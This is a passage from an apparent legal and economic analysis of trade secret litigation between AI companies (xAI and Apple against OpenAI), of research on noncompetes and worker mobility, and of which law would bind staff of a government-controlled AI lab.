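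On June 15, Lin rejected this version too and did not allow another attempt. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she first considered whether OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. xAI argued that OpenAI had chosen him because it was behind in his specialty, had asked him to present a past project, and had put its own post-training staff in the audience. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work. She reasoned that an engineer can discuss technical aspects of a project without revealing secrets, and that xAI had offered no facts suggesting OpenAI asked for more.

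OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the talk could have suggested inducement only if OpenAI knew or should have known that he had revealed a trade secret. To show this, xAI relied partly on the words "confidential material" on the first slide. Lin objected that Li might have used the slides as notes and never shown them, or that the interviewers might have thought the label referred to his promise to keep OpenAI's hiring process confidential. Even if they understood that xAI considered the material confidential, Lin reasoned, they might not have known it was a trade secret, since companies treat plenty of ordinary information as confidential.

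She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant had allegedly received a report marked with Genentech's name and the word "confidential" and been told not to show it to others. A laboratory's lawyers might well respond by putting the company's name on every internal slide, but that won't help if the researcher speaks from memory.

Lin's other ground could matter more in later cases. She wrote that even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing, it had only received the information, and "mere passive receipt" is not acquisition under the DTSA. She relied partly on *Silvaco v. Intel*, where the California court reasoned that people don't ordinarily acquire something by accident.

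This part of the ruling is less convincing. OpenAI had allegedly invited Li, chosen the kind of talk and sent specialists to listen, which suggests that it did not hear the information by accident. If the listeners also knew that they were hearing a rival's secrets, most people would say that they had acquired them. On Lin's reading, a laboratory might not be liable for knowingly receiving a rival's model weights in an unsolicited email until it did something with them. The employer would then have to prove use, which is very hard with a trained model. But Lin had already dismissed the claim because xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets, so the outcome did not depend on this point. Other judges are also free to disagree with her.

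If the case had gone forward, xAI would still have had to connect its methods to an OpenAI model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests following the approach in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), another northern California case about self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive and its head of hardware had allegedly copied its code for a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that, according to WeRide's expert, nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position as WeRide, whose code was written for that position. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

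That approach works well against a new company with no earlier product, but it would be much less useful against OpenAI, which was already training frontier models.

On July 13 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. Mondaq, writing before any decision on the motion, explains that OpenAI has to show both that the claim was baseless and that xAI brought it in bad faith. To show that the claim was baseless, OpenAI cited Lin's statement that xAI had alleged only passive receipt. To show bad faith, it said that it had written to xAI before the suit to ask for evidence, and that Musk had posted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers had a copy. A million dollars is trivial for either company, but a smaller laboratory thinking of suing over a few departures might take it more seriously.

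### Apple v. OpenAI

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Liu was an electrical engineer at Apple. Tan oversaw product design there and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The suit concerns hardware, not methods for training models. OpenAI is developing consumer devices, the first of which will reportedly be a smart speaker.

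Apple's complaint, unlike xAI's, alleges that confidential information was actively taken. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, used a flaw in Apple's login system to reach its network after leaving, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. He allegedly also coached a colleague still at Apple on how to copy files without alerting its security team. Mondaq contrasts these allegations with the passive receipt of information in xAI's case.

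Apple also accused Tan of using job interviews to collect secrets. It alleged that he asked candidates about unreleased products by their internal code names and told them to bring "actual parts" for show and tell. One candidate allegedly replied that he hadn't known people could take those out of the office. According to Apple, Tan and others also gave recruits an internal Apple document on how the company checks departing employees, which Apple cites as proof that OpenAI knew about the recruits' duties of secrecy. Apple also alleged that OpenAI or io misled one of Apple's suppliers into performing Apple's secret metal-finishing technique for them.

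OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In early August it asked the judge to dismiss Apple's trade secret suit, arguing that Apple relied on speculation and false descriptions (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*). OpenAI can also cite a useful precedent from a case Apple won. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court held that a company can't sue a former employee merely for using their own knowledge in a new job, because that would amount to imposing a noncompete afterwards.

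Apple did not ask the court to bar anyone from working at OpenAI, which was probably sensible for practical as well as legal reasons. A ban on Liu or Tan would have done little about information that Apple believed had already spread through OpenAI's hardware group, and it would have supported OpenAI's claim that the suit was really meant to stop people from leaving. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level," according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

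Judge Edward Davila has mostly sided with Apple so far, though only on preliminary matters. On October 13 he ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and other hiring documents concerning former Apple employees who had applied to its hardware and robotics groups. But he refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes, as Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reported. Experts for both sides had already examined the evidence about Liu. Apple's concluded that in March 2026 he had used a file containing Apple's trade secrets, and OpenAI's disagreed.

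The next day Davila said at a hearing that he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce the promise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered" to stop using its information. If Apple is referring to this agreement, it slightly overstates what happened, because OpenAI made the promise voluntarily and the judge did not find that OpenAI had misappropriated anything.

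About two weeks later, Davila gave Apple access to more evidence. TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini* reports that Apple may examine a personal computer, several accounts, and records of what Liu did with AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Codex from January 23, 2026. xAI's case against OpenAI ended before xAI could demand similar records.

On November 27 OpenAI countersued, alleging that an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and then described an unreleased OpenAI product to senior Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's confidential information through this person. OpenAI also accused Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI. One supplier allegedly moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to keep it separate from Apple's, which raised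 OpenAI's costs, according to Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*.

*Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that part of OpenAI's countersuit challenges Apple's employment contracts. OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it, and it objects to confidentiality terms it considers too broad and to a one-year ban on former employees recruiting their old colleagues. The challenge to the recruiting ban looks strong on its face, because California judges have voided similar promises since *AMN* in 2018. Even if OpenAI wins on that point, Apple could still have a valid claim over stolen files.

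Apple responded within days by asking to expand its complaint. It now says it has identified 481 stolen trade secrets, and that Tan moved tens of thousands of files from a company laptop to his own computer and obscured the confidentiality markings on some of them. According to Engadget's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*, the files included mock-ups of possible products, component costs and lists of employees' salaries and ratings. OpenAI replied that Apple's policies trap employees who want to leave. The number of claimed secrets may fall, as it did in Waymo's case, from 121 at the start to eight by the time of trial.

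The trial is due to start on July 19, 2027. No court has yet found that either company stole anything.

### Files, memory and the new employer

California voids nearly every employee noncompete, yet judges there barred both Levandowski and Li from working in their own specialty for a time. In each case, the judge acted on evidence that the engineer had copied a large number of files, and the order was meant mainly to keep those files from spreading. California's ban on noncompetes therefore protects a researcher who leaves with source code much less than one who leaves with only what they remember. Even a short order can do lasting damage, because the new employer may not wait for it to end.

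None of the judges restricted anyone's work because of what that person remembered. This is only weak evidence of how a California court would treat a case about memory alone. Since a California court rejected inevitable disclosure in *Whyte* in 2002, employers with no evidence of copying or threatened misuse have had little reason to seek such an order, so few judges have had to refuse one. Even in New York, where a valid noncompete could have barred Palantir's former employees from competing, the orders against them were based on their messages and copying, not their expertise.

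Lin's June ruling protects the new employer more than the researcher. She did not hold that Li was free to describe xAI's training recipes in an interview. If he did so, xAI may still have a claim against him for breaking his confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. A candidate who reveals too much when answering a technical question could therefore be liable even if the company that asked it is not.

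A new employer does not become liable just by hiring people from a rival, whether it hires eight or 400. The former employer has to connect the new employer to the secrets, for example by showing that an interviewer asked for prototypes or that an employee used stolen files at work. Apple's allegations would do that if it can prove them, but xAI's did not, even assuming they were true.

The order about Liu's AI tools, in which Davila allowed Apple to read what Liu typed into them, is the most practical warning for the San Francisco researcher who took nothing. AI researchers now do much of their work by giving instructions to coding agents. Remembering a training recipe leaves no record, but a researcher who types the old employer's data proportions into an agent at the new job creates a dated record in their own words.

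## What the evidence shows about mobility and innovation

Court records leave out workers who stayed because of a noncompete and those who left without their employers suing. Comparing workers with and without noncompetes would also mislead, because employers may ask for them mostly from the people they most want to keep. Economists therefore compare job changes in states that changed their law with job changes over the same years in states that did not. No such study appears to cover frontier AI laboratories. The closest ones follow inventors, engineers and technology workers.

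### Noncompetes that no court would enforce

In a 2014 survey of American workers by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 38.1% of those in the labor force had agreed to a noncompete at some point and 18.1% were working under one, according to Dogan and Slater. Only about a tenth of the people with noncompetes had bargained over them. Engineers may not have much more opportunity to bargain. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) cites a survey of electrical engineers in which, about 70% of the time, employers asked for the noncompete only after the engineer had accepted the job. The paper also cites a finding that 58% of large public companies in California used noncompetes between 1992 and 2004, although the state's courts would not enforce them.

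Noncompetes seem to affect mobility even where they are void. Starr, Prescott and Bishara's *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018) used the 2014 survey to study how long people stayed in their jobs and where they went next. Noncompetes were correlated with both to a similar degree in states that enforce them and states that do not. The correlation may partly reflect which workers sign, but it fits the low rate of bargaining, since many people probably never find out that their noncompete is void.

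That kind of deterrence should be weakest among AI researchers, because a rival that wants to hire one has a strong incentive to pay for a lawyer who will explain section 16600.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed several old statutes, including the one containing the ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention noncompetes as a motive, and a Michigan lawyer later recalled that "we backed our way into it." The accidental repeal is useful to researchers because the reasons for it were unrelated to how often engineers were changing jobs.

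Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors from job to job. A patent names the inventor and usually the employer, so if an inventor's successive patents have different owners, the inventor has probably changed jobs. The January 2008 draft of the paper covered 98,468 inventors and 372,908 patents. It estimated that the change in Michigan's noncompete law reduced the rate of switching employers by 19.8% among Michigan inventors outside the car industry, compared with inventors in ten states it classed as not enforcing noncompetes. For example, if ten in a hundred inventors would otherwise have moved in a given year, about eight would have moved after the change.

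The effect was larger for specialists. An inventor who was one standard deviation more specialized than average had a further 12.4% reduction. The authors think this is because a programmer with common skills can find work outside the old employer's industry, while a speech recognition scientist mostly gets offers from competitors.

Michigan's own mobility leveled off after 1985 rather than falling, while mobility elsewhere kept rising, so the result depends mostly on the comparison with other states. The choice of comparison states is questionable because it includes Connecticut, Minnesota and Washington, whose courts enforced reasonable noncompetes at the time. This has little effect on the estimate of job changes, which only requires that the law in those states stayed the same.

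The 2015 study by Marx and colleagues asked whether inventors left Michigan for states that did not enforce noncompetes. The share of patents that revealed such a move rose from 0.24% to 0.32% in Michigan and fell from 0.20% to 0.13% in the comparison states. Some of those moves must have been to places where employers could use noncompetes too, which is a problem for the study, but the result held when moves to California were left out, and the study found no matching inflow of inventors. The rates are low, but the largest rise, from 0.21% to 0.51%, was among inventors with many collaborators, whom a state would least like to lose.

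One engineer at an internet search company described how a noncompete can push workers to California. He had an offer from a competitor's New York office, but when his old employer threatened to sue, the competitor moved the job to California. An AI laboratory in New York or Seattle that relies on noncompetes may also push people to California, where many of its rivals already are.

Other Michigan workers changed fields instead. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that technical professionals there became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and that those who switched earned less. Their old employers kept them from joining competitors, but much of their knowledge probably went unused.

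### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

In 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for employees of technology businesses. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues found that mobility rose by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%. The law also banned promises not to recruit colleagues, as Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) points out, so the noncompete ban may not fully explain these increases.

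Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared technology workers across states. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers who started where noncompetes were unenforceable. States differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one from Hawaii. UCLA Anderson Review, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, reports that high earners started out more underpaid and lost more ground over time, so high pay did not protect workers from the effect, at least at the salaries studied.

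The University of Michigan's *Locked in*, a 2017 version of the research, also estimated that technology workers would stay in their jobs 7.5% longer, relative to other workers, if California enforced noncompetes as Florida did. That would add less than four months to a four-year job. The estimate predates Florida's CHOICE Act, which is much harsher than the Florida law used in the estimate.

### A doctrine that courts rarely use

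After reviewing the cases state by state, Dogan and Slater concluded that courts "almost never" use inevitable disclosure to stop an employee without a noncompete from taking a new job. If the doctrine keeps people from changing jobs, it must do so mainly through fear of a lawsuit.

In *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, Png and Samila found that engineers and scientists moved between employers about 15% more in states where a court had ruled against the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions*, Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues (2018) found that after courts in a state recognized the doctrine, firms there took on more debt relative to their rivals, and managers and people in related jobs became less likely to move to competitors. The proposed explanation for the added debt is that a company less worried about losing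 its secrets can take more financial risk.

Dogan and Slater checked the court decisions in the Klasa study and found that several did not recognize the inevitable disclosure doctrine in the form the study describes. The Connecticut case enforced a written noncompete, the Missouri court found the doctrine inapplicable to the facts, and the Kansas court declined to decide whether the doctrine existed there. Dogan and Slater still accept the study's result as evidence that employers and employees respond to hints about the law. That is possible, since a company's lawyers can quote a hint in a threatening letter. But if the dates of these decisions don't mark real changes in the law, the study may also have measured something else that was changing in those states.

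*A Spanner in the Works*, by Kannan, Pinheiro and Turtle, found that adopting the inevitable disclosure doctrine did not lead companies to spend more on research. Companies did raise investment in equipment and machinery by 3.5%, Penn State reports. The data run from 1977 to 2011 and include more than 106,000 observations, each covering one company in one year, according to ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*. The same doubt applies to this study, which counts 21 states as having adopted the doctrine at some point, far more than Dogan and Slater do.

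Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed individual inventors and found that the inevitable disclosure doctrine harmed innovation as measured by their patents. Some of the decline seems to come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. The results also fit the idea that inventors have less reason to show outsiders how good they are if they can't easily take an outside offer. The study found no support for the more obvious explanation that people who move less combine fewer ideas from different companies.

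Wu (2024) provides some support for that idea, and the people it studied resemble AI researchers more closely than those in the other studies. Wu matched the LinkedIn profiles of people with computer science doctorates to their dissertations and conference papers. Those with a new paper were more likely than similar coworkers to change employers within a year. A laboratory that stops its staff from publishing might therefore keep some of them longer without any legal restraint, because rivals would know less about who did what. But the field is small, so rivals probably find out who the best people are anyway.

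*Can You Keep a Secret?* used state noncompete bans and court filings to show that trade secret claims fell in the long run after the bans, even though people changed jobs more often. Lawyers often say the opposite, that employers bring more trade secret suits when they can't use noncompetes, and Weld's article gives this as one reason for the recent rise in suits. Court rulings that endorsed inevitable disclosure led to more claims of both kinds. AI companies may be an exception, but the general rise in suits needs some other explanation.

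### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The best-known argument against noncompetes compares Silicon Valley with the area along Route 128, the highway around Boston. Both had many leading electronics companies in the 1970s, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, gave much of the credit to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and talked to people at other firms.

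In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that the culture had a legal cause, since California would not enforce noncompetes and Massachusetts would. An engineer who moves takes along know-how that trade secret law can't fully police, and the next employer builds on it. Each company loses something when its people leave, but it also hires from others, and the region gains from the faster spread of ideas. No company would give up noncompetes alone, since it would then lose people to rivals that had kept theirs. California's ban made them all do so at once, though nobody had designed it to.

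Later research gave this partial support. A 2003 study by Stuart and Sorenson, as described by Marx and colleagues, found that after biotechnology companies in a region went public or were bought, proportionally more new biotechnology firms followed in states that did not enforce noncompetes. In 2006 Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers in California changed jobs within their region more often than those elsewhere, but they could not rule out local culture as the reason. They found no such difference outside the computer industry, although California's ban on noncompetes covers every occupation, so the ban may permit frequent moves without being enough to cause them.

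Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman made the fullest case against Gilson in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020). They argue that the legal difference between the states was smaller than it looks. California companies could use stock that vested over several years to keep employees, and could sue over trade secrets, while Massachusetts judges did not enforce every noncompete. They also argue that Boston would have suffered whatever its judges did, because many Route 128 companies made minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers.

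This is a strong objection to the claim that section 16600 made Silicon Valley, because comparing two regions cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of their other differences. It is a much weaker objection to the evidence from Hawaii, which does not depend on the history of either region.

Critics of Gilson can also cite Michigan. Dogan and Slater mention a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study that found no harm to startups from noncompete enforcement after the 1985 change. Enforcement can apparently reduce inventors' mobility without reducing the number of new companies, at least in an economy like Michigan's.

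### Investment in research and training

Supporters of noncompetes argue that companies invest less if departing employees can take the results to a rival. When an AI laboratory pays for two hundred failed training runs, its researchers gain valuable knowledge, and a rival can get part of it for one researcher's salary. By this argument, the laboratory would run fewer experiments if it could not keep those researchers.

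*A Review of the Economic Evidence on Noncompete Agreements* reports that stricter noncompete enforcement tends to go with more investment in training and capital, but also with lower wages and mobility. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Starr in which employers offered significantly more training where noncompetes were enforceable. The workers did not earn more as a result, and those under strong noncompetes earned about 4% less per hour.

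*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023, revised January 2026) finds that when states made noncompetes easier to enforce, companies invested more in research and development, but inventors moved less and the number of patents fell. The paper concludes that the extra investment did not make up for the loss, and that the decline in patents was a real decline in innovation.

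*Can You Keep a Secret?* found that firms seem to rely more on secrecy after a state bans noncompetes, which is evidence against the objection that companies had merely begun to keep their inventions secret. The current evidence that restraints encourage spending on research is fairly good, but the evidence that they increase innovation overall is weak.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted these numbers. Ferguson treated the higher wages expected from the FTC's ban as redistribution and a reason to oppose the ban. Others think people should be free to leave a job whether or not this produces more patents. People also disagree about whose gains count. The law professor Orly Lobel argues that even companies that lose people benefit, since former employees remain useful contacts and some come back. She and Gilson treat the spread of knowledge as a good thing. A laboratory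 that considers its training recipe dangerous in a rival's hands would see the same spread as a harm, and studies of mobility cannot show that it is wrong.

### How much applies to frontier AI staff

The finding about specialists probably applies most directly to pretraining researchers, since nearly every job that uses their full skill is at a competitor. The averages may also understate the effect of a noncompete on people who signed one, because they include many people who never did.

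High pay and strong demand for AI researchers weaken the effect of noncompetes, because a competitor can cover legal costs, wait several months for someone it badly wants, or offer a job in California. Zeki's figures on hiring and departures at Google DeepMind are among the better public data on movement between AI laboratories, but they can't isolate the effect of DeepMind's noncompetes. A study comparing DeepMind staff who had noncompetes with colleagues in similar jobs who did not would be useful, but none seems to have been published.

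These percentages are also hard to apply to secrets. Cutting departures by a fifth helps a company keep its workforce, but it does much less to keep a training recipe from a rival, which may need only one of the people who know it. If eight such people leave instead of ten, the recipe is hardly any safer.

Delaying a researcher's move might protect the recipe, but the patent studies measure delay poorly. They count an inventor who waits a year before joining a competitor as having moved, just like one who joins the next day. Patents don't show exactly when the inventor moved, or whether the inventor spent the time in between on paid leave. The studies could therefore miss the main benefit of a six-month restraint to an AI laboratory.

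The results on innovation also apply less well to AI than the results on mobility. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI because companies publish some of their methods and keep many others secret. A fall in patenting among Michigan engineers is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier laboratory would train better models if its staff could not leave.

### People who never join

Restraints can also deter people from taking a job. A Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues that employers there first valued noncompetes as a "hiring shield" and later realized that they had lost a "hiring sword." Noncompetes helped companies keep their own engineers but also made it harder to hire engineers from other companies.

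Workers who expect a restraint may ask for more money. Kannan and colleagues found that where courts adopted inevitable disclosure, starting wages rose but wage growth later in a career slowed. They suggest that young workers want a premium for joining an employer that will later have more power over them. This explanation assumes that workers know a good deal about a doctrine whose status confuses even judges. The explanation is more believable for a noncompete that a candidate can read before signing.

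Nondisclosure agreements may have a similar effect. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, studied state laws restricting agreements that bar employees from discussing problems at work. After the laws passed, working conditions improved and employers filled vacancies more quickly. The paper is an early draft, and it concerns complaints about the workplace, not technical secrets. It suggests that a reputation for silencing staff can slow hiring, but it gives no reason to think that researchers avoid laboratories that protect their code.

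Most employees can't react to a noncompete they first see after accepting the job. Leading AI researchers often have several offers and may have a lawyer read each contract. A noncompete is therefore likely to hurt a laboratory more when it recruits them than when it recruits ordinary engineers.

Suppose a researcher can earn $4 million a year in San Francisco with no noncompete, and expects to change jobs after three years. A laboratory elsewhere that wants an unpaid twelve-month noncompete would have to pay about $5.3 million a year for three years to match what the researcher would earn in San Francisco over four. It could instead pay the researcher's $4 million salary during the idle year. Neither payment makes up for a year away from the field, so some candidates would probably refuse either offer.

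## Which law a state-controlled lab would answer to

California voids private employers' noncompetes, but no state has the same power over the federal government. After a federal takeover, the ban in section 16600 might still protect the San Francisco researcher, depending mainly on who then employed the researcher. Even if the ban did not apply, the government would need another law allowing it to restrict the researcher's next job, and no such law seems to exist for most federal staff.

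### What states may regulate

Under intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the national bank. Congress can waive the immunity, but must do so clearly. Under a separate rule, preemption, the Constitution or a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it.

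In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Kentucky could make federal installations get state air pollution permits. The installations included Army bases, a uranium plant and Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) power plants. Kentucky lost because the Clean Air Act required federal facilities to meet state pollution requirements but, in the Court's view, did not clearly require them to get state permits. The Washington State Attorney General's Office accepted the principle that a state needs permission from Congress to regulate federal facilities. When asked whether Washington could regulate radioactive emissions from a federal nuclear plant, it began by looking for an act of Congress that allowed it.

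The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule against discrimination in *United States v. Washington* (2022). In 2018 Washington had passed a workers' compensation law for certain people who worked, directly or indirectly, for the United States at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site. The Court unanimously struck it down because it singled out the federal government without its consent, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* (2022). California therefore could not pass a law that freed only the staff of federally controlled laboratories from their noncompetes. Section 16600 doesn't have this problem, since it covers private employers generally.

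A neutral law can be valid even if it costs the government money. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required out-of-state distillers that supplied military bases to label every bottle and file monthly reports. Some suppliers raised their prices or stopped delivering. The Court upheld the rules five to four because they bound the suppliers and not the bases. So a contractor running a laboratory could not escape section 16600 just by showing that the ban made it more expensive to keep staff.

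### Agencies and government corporations

If the laboratory became part of a federal agency, section 16600 almost certainly could not bind it. California would be regulating the federal government directly if it voided an agency's agreements with its employees or let employees sue the agency for a civil violation, and Congress does not appear to have consented to either. No court seems to have ruled on this question for noncompetes, probably because agencies hardly ever use them.

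A government corporation would probably have the same protection from state regulation, as TVA's power plants did in Kentucky, but its charter could change this. TVA's charter lets people sue it, and in *Thacker v. TVA* (2019) the Supreme Court applied that permission to TVA's commercial activities. Permission to sue is not consent to state regulation, though. Congress can also declare that a corporation it created is not a department or agency of the United States, as it did with the passenger railroad Amtrak. A similar clause would weaken an AI laboratory's claim to immunity.

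### Contractors at government sites

It is less clear which law applies to a laboratory that a contractor runs on a government site. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a worker injured at a federally owned, privately operated nuclear fuel plant in Ohio sought the extra compensation that the state awards when an employer has broken a state safety rule. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that states may not directly regulate a federally owned plant, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorizes them to. It allowed the award because a 1936 statute had given that authorization. Duff explained on the legal website SCOTUSblog that Congress passed the statute after the Court held that state workers' compensation laws could not apply at federal facilities. There is no similar statute about noncompetes, so a contractor in California could argue that, under *Goodyear*, section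 16600 does not apply to it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) greatly weakens that argument. Fluor was a military contractor at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked there set off a suicide bomb that killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to stop him, sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the man. The Court held 6–3 that federal law did not block the suit. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a statute provides otherwise, even if this indirectly burdens the government. He cited, among other examples, a 1943 decision that let a state apply its milk prices to a dairy supplying soldiers.

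The two decisions can be reconciled, because *Goodyear* was about regulating a federal plant and *Hencely* was about a company's liability for its own conduct. Section 16600 seems closer to *Hencely*, because it governs a promise between a company and its employee and does not affect what the laboratory builds or how. A contractor has a better case against a state law that would stop the government's work altogether. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that California probably could not ban private immigration detention centers, because that would override the federal government's decision to use them. California's ban on noncompetes, by contrast, only makes it easier for a contractor's staff to leave.

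The government might help the contractor by ordering it to use noncompetes. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, as the federal contract required. The Supreme Court held that state law can't make a manufacturer liable for a design if the government approved precise specifications, and the manufacturer followed them and disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government. The Court contrasted this with an order for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity, which the manufacturer can fulfill while obeying a state safety law.

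A contract requiring a laboratory's operator to "protect sensitive knowledge" would be like the air conditioner order in *Boyle*, because the operator could comply without a noncompete, by using nondisclosure agreements and retention pay. A contract that required a twelve-month noncompete would be more like the order for the hatch. This is an inference from cases about injuries, and it assumes that the agency had the power to demand the noncompete. *Hencely* suggests that the Court will read *Boyle* narrowly. The Department of Energy's standard terms for its laboratories currently require the operator to comply with applicable state laws, which weighs against displacing those laws.

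The companies that run the national laboratories do not seem to rely on noncompetes to keep scientists. Staff generally assign their inventions to the company. Those with security clearances also make a lasting promise to protect classified information, and get a security briefing when they leave. Sandia National Laboratories has even encouraged some departures through a program that began in 1994. Employees could leave to start or join a company that would use the laboratory's technology, and were guaranteed a job if they returned within two years.

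### Federal enclaves

The applicable law can also depend on whether the laboratory is in a federal enclave, which is land where the state has given up its power to make laws. State laws in force at the time of the transfer generally continue to apply there as federal law, but later ones do not, unless Congress adopts them or the state kept the right to apply them. In *James Stewart & Co. v. Sadrakula* (1940), a worker had fallen to his death while building a post office in New York. The Supreme Court let his family rely on a state safety law that was older than the transfer of the land.

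The main sentence of Section 16600 dates from 1872, and the federal government acquired the site of what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, east of San Francisco, in 1942. Under this rule, the sentence would apply there even if the site counts as an enclave.

The later additions are less likely to apply. In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), the federal appeals court for New Mexico and neighboring states rejected claims by a contractor's former employee at an air base, because New Mexico's courts first recognized such claims after the 1954 transfer. On that reasoning, a researcher in an older Californian enclave could not use the right to sue that the legislature created in 2023. An employer might argue that *Edwards* (2008) also came too late, and that narrow noncompetes are therefore still allowed there. The better answer is that *Edwards* interpreted the old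 sentence and did not add a new rule.

Many sites would not be federal enclaves. Since 1940 the federal government has had to formally accept jurisdiction over a site to make it an enclave, so buying or leasing a building is not enough. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory stands on land belonging to the University of California. Congress gave jurisdiction over Los Alamos back to New Mexico in 1949. If the government bought a San Francisco office tower and hired a company to train models there, section 16600 would normally cover the company's staff.

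### Private companies under government control

A private company that the government controls through shares, votes or board seats would remain subject to section 16600 in nearly every case. In 1824 Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. After General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy, the Treasury held about 61% of the company, but GM still had to follow state employment law. A golden share that covered staffing would let the government veto an employment policy, but it would not let the company enforce a contract that California treats as void.

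Outside California, government control doesn't prevent a company from using noncompetes. Freddie Mac, a mortgage company that a federal regulator has controlled since 2008, has disclosed noncompetes for its senior executives. It is based in Virginia, which allows noncompetes for well-paid employees.

### Authority to impose a noncompete

Immunity only means that California can't stop a federal agency from using noncompetes. The agency would still need authority from Congress to impose them. Most federal employees hold their positions by appointment rather than by contract, and statutes and regulations set their pay, their duties and the grounds for dismissing them. Managers can't add terms as freely as a private employer can. Courts have often refused to enforce managers' promises about pay or promotion because no law authorized those promises.

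Congress has authorized some stay-or-pay terms for federal employees. An agency can pay a recruitment bonus in return for a promise to serve for up to four years, and an employee who has received long training at public expense may have to stay for three times as long as the training lasted or repay its cost. California's new limits on stay-or-pay terms could not apply to these federal terms, which make leaving expensive but don't restrict where the employee goes next.

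Section 207 of title 18, the main statute on what federal employees do after they leave, restricts their attempts to influence the government but does not address their know-how. Former employees may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence it on a contract, lawsuit or other specific matter that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not lobby their former department or help a foreign government influence federal decisions.

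A researcher who left a federal laboratory could therefore start work on a rival's training run the next day, but could not negotiate with the government for the rival over a contract the researcher had helped manage. Section 207 makes an exception for giving the government scientific or technological information.

Congress has banned a few groups from certain jobs. Some procurement officials must wait a year before accepting pay from a major contractor they dealt with, and senior bank examiners may not work for a bank they recently examined. The closest model for an AI laboratory is a 2022 law on former intelligence staff in sensitive positions. It bars them permanently from certain work for the governments of China, Russia and a few other countries, and for thirty months from similar work for other foreign governments, though officials can grant waivers. None of these laws would keep an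 ordinary researcher from joining an American AI company.

There seems to be no public example of a federal agency imposing a general noncompete on its civil servants. Agencies may believe they lack the power to impose one, or they may never have needed to, since most have no competitors.

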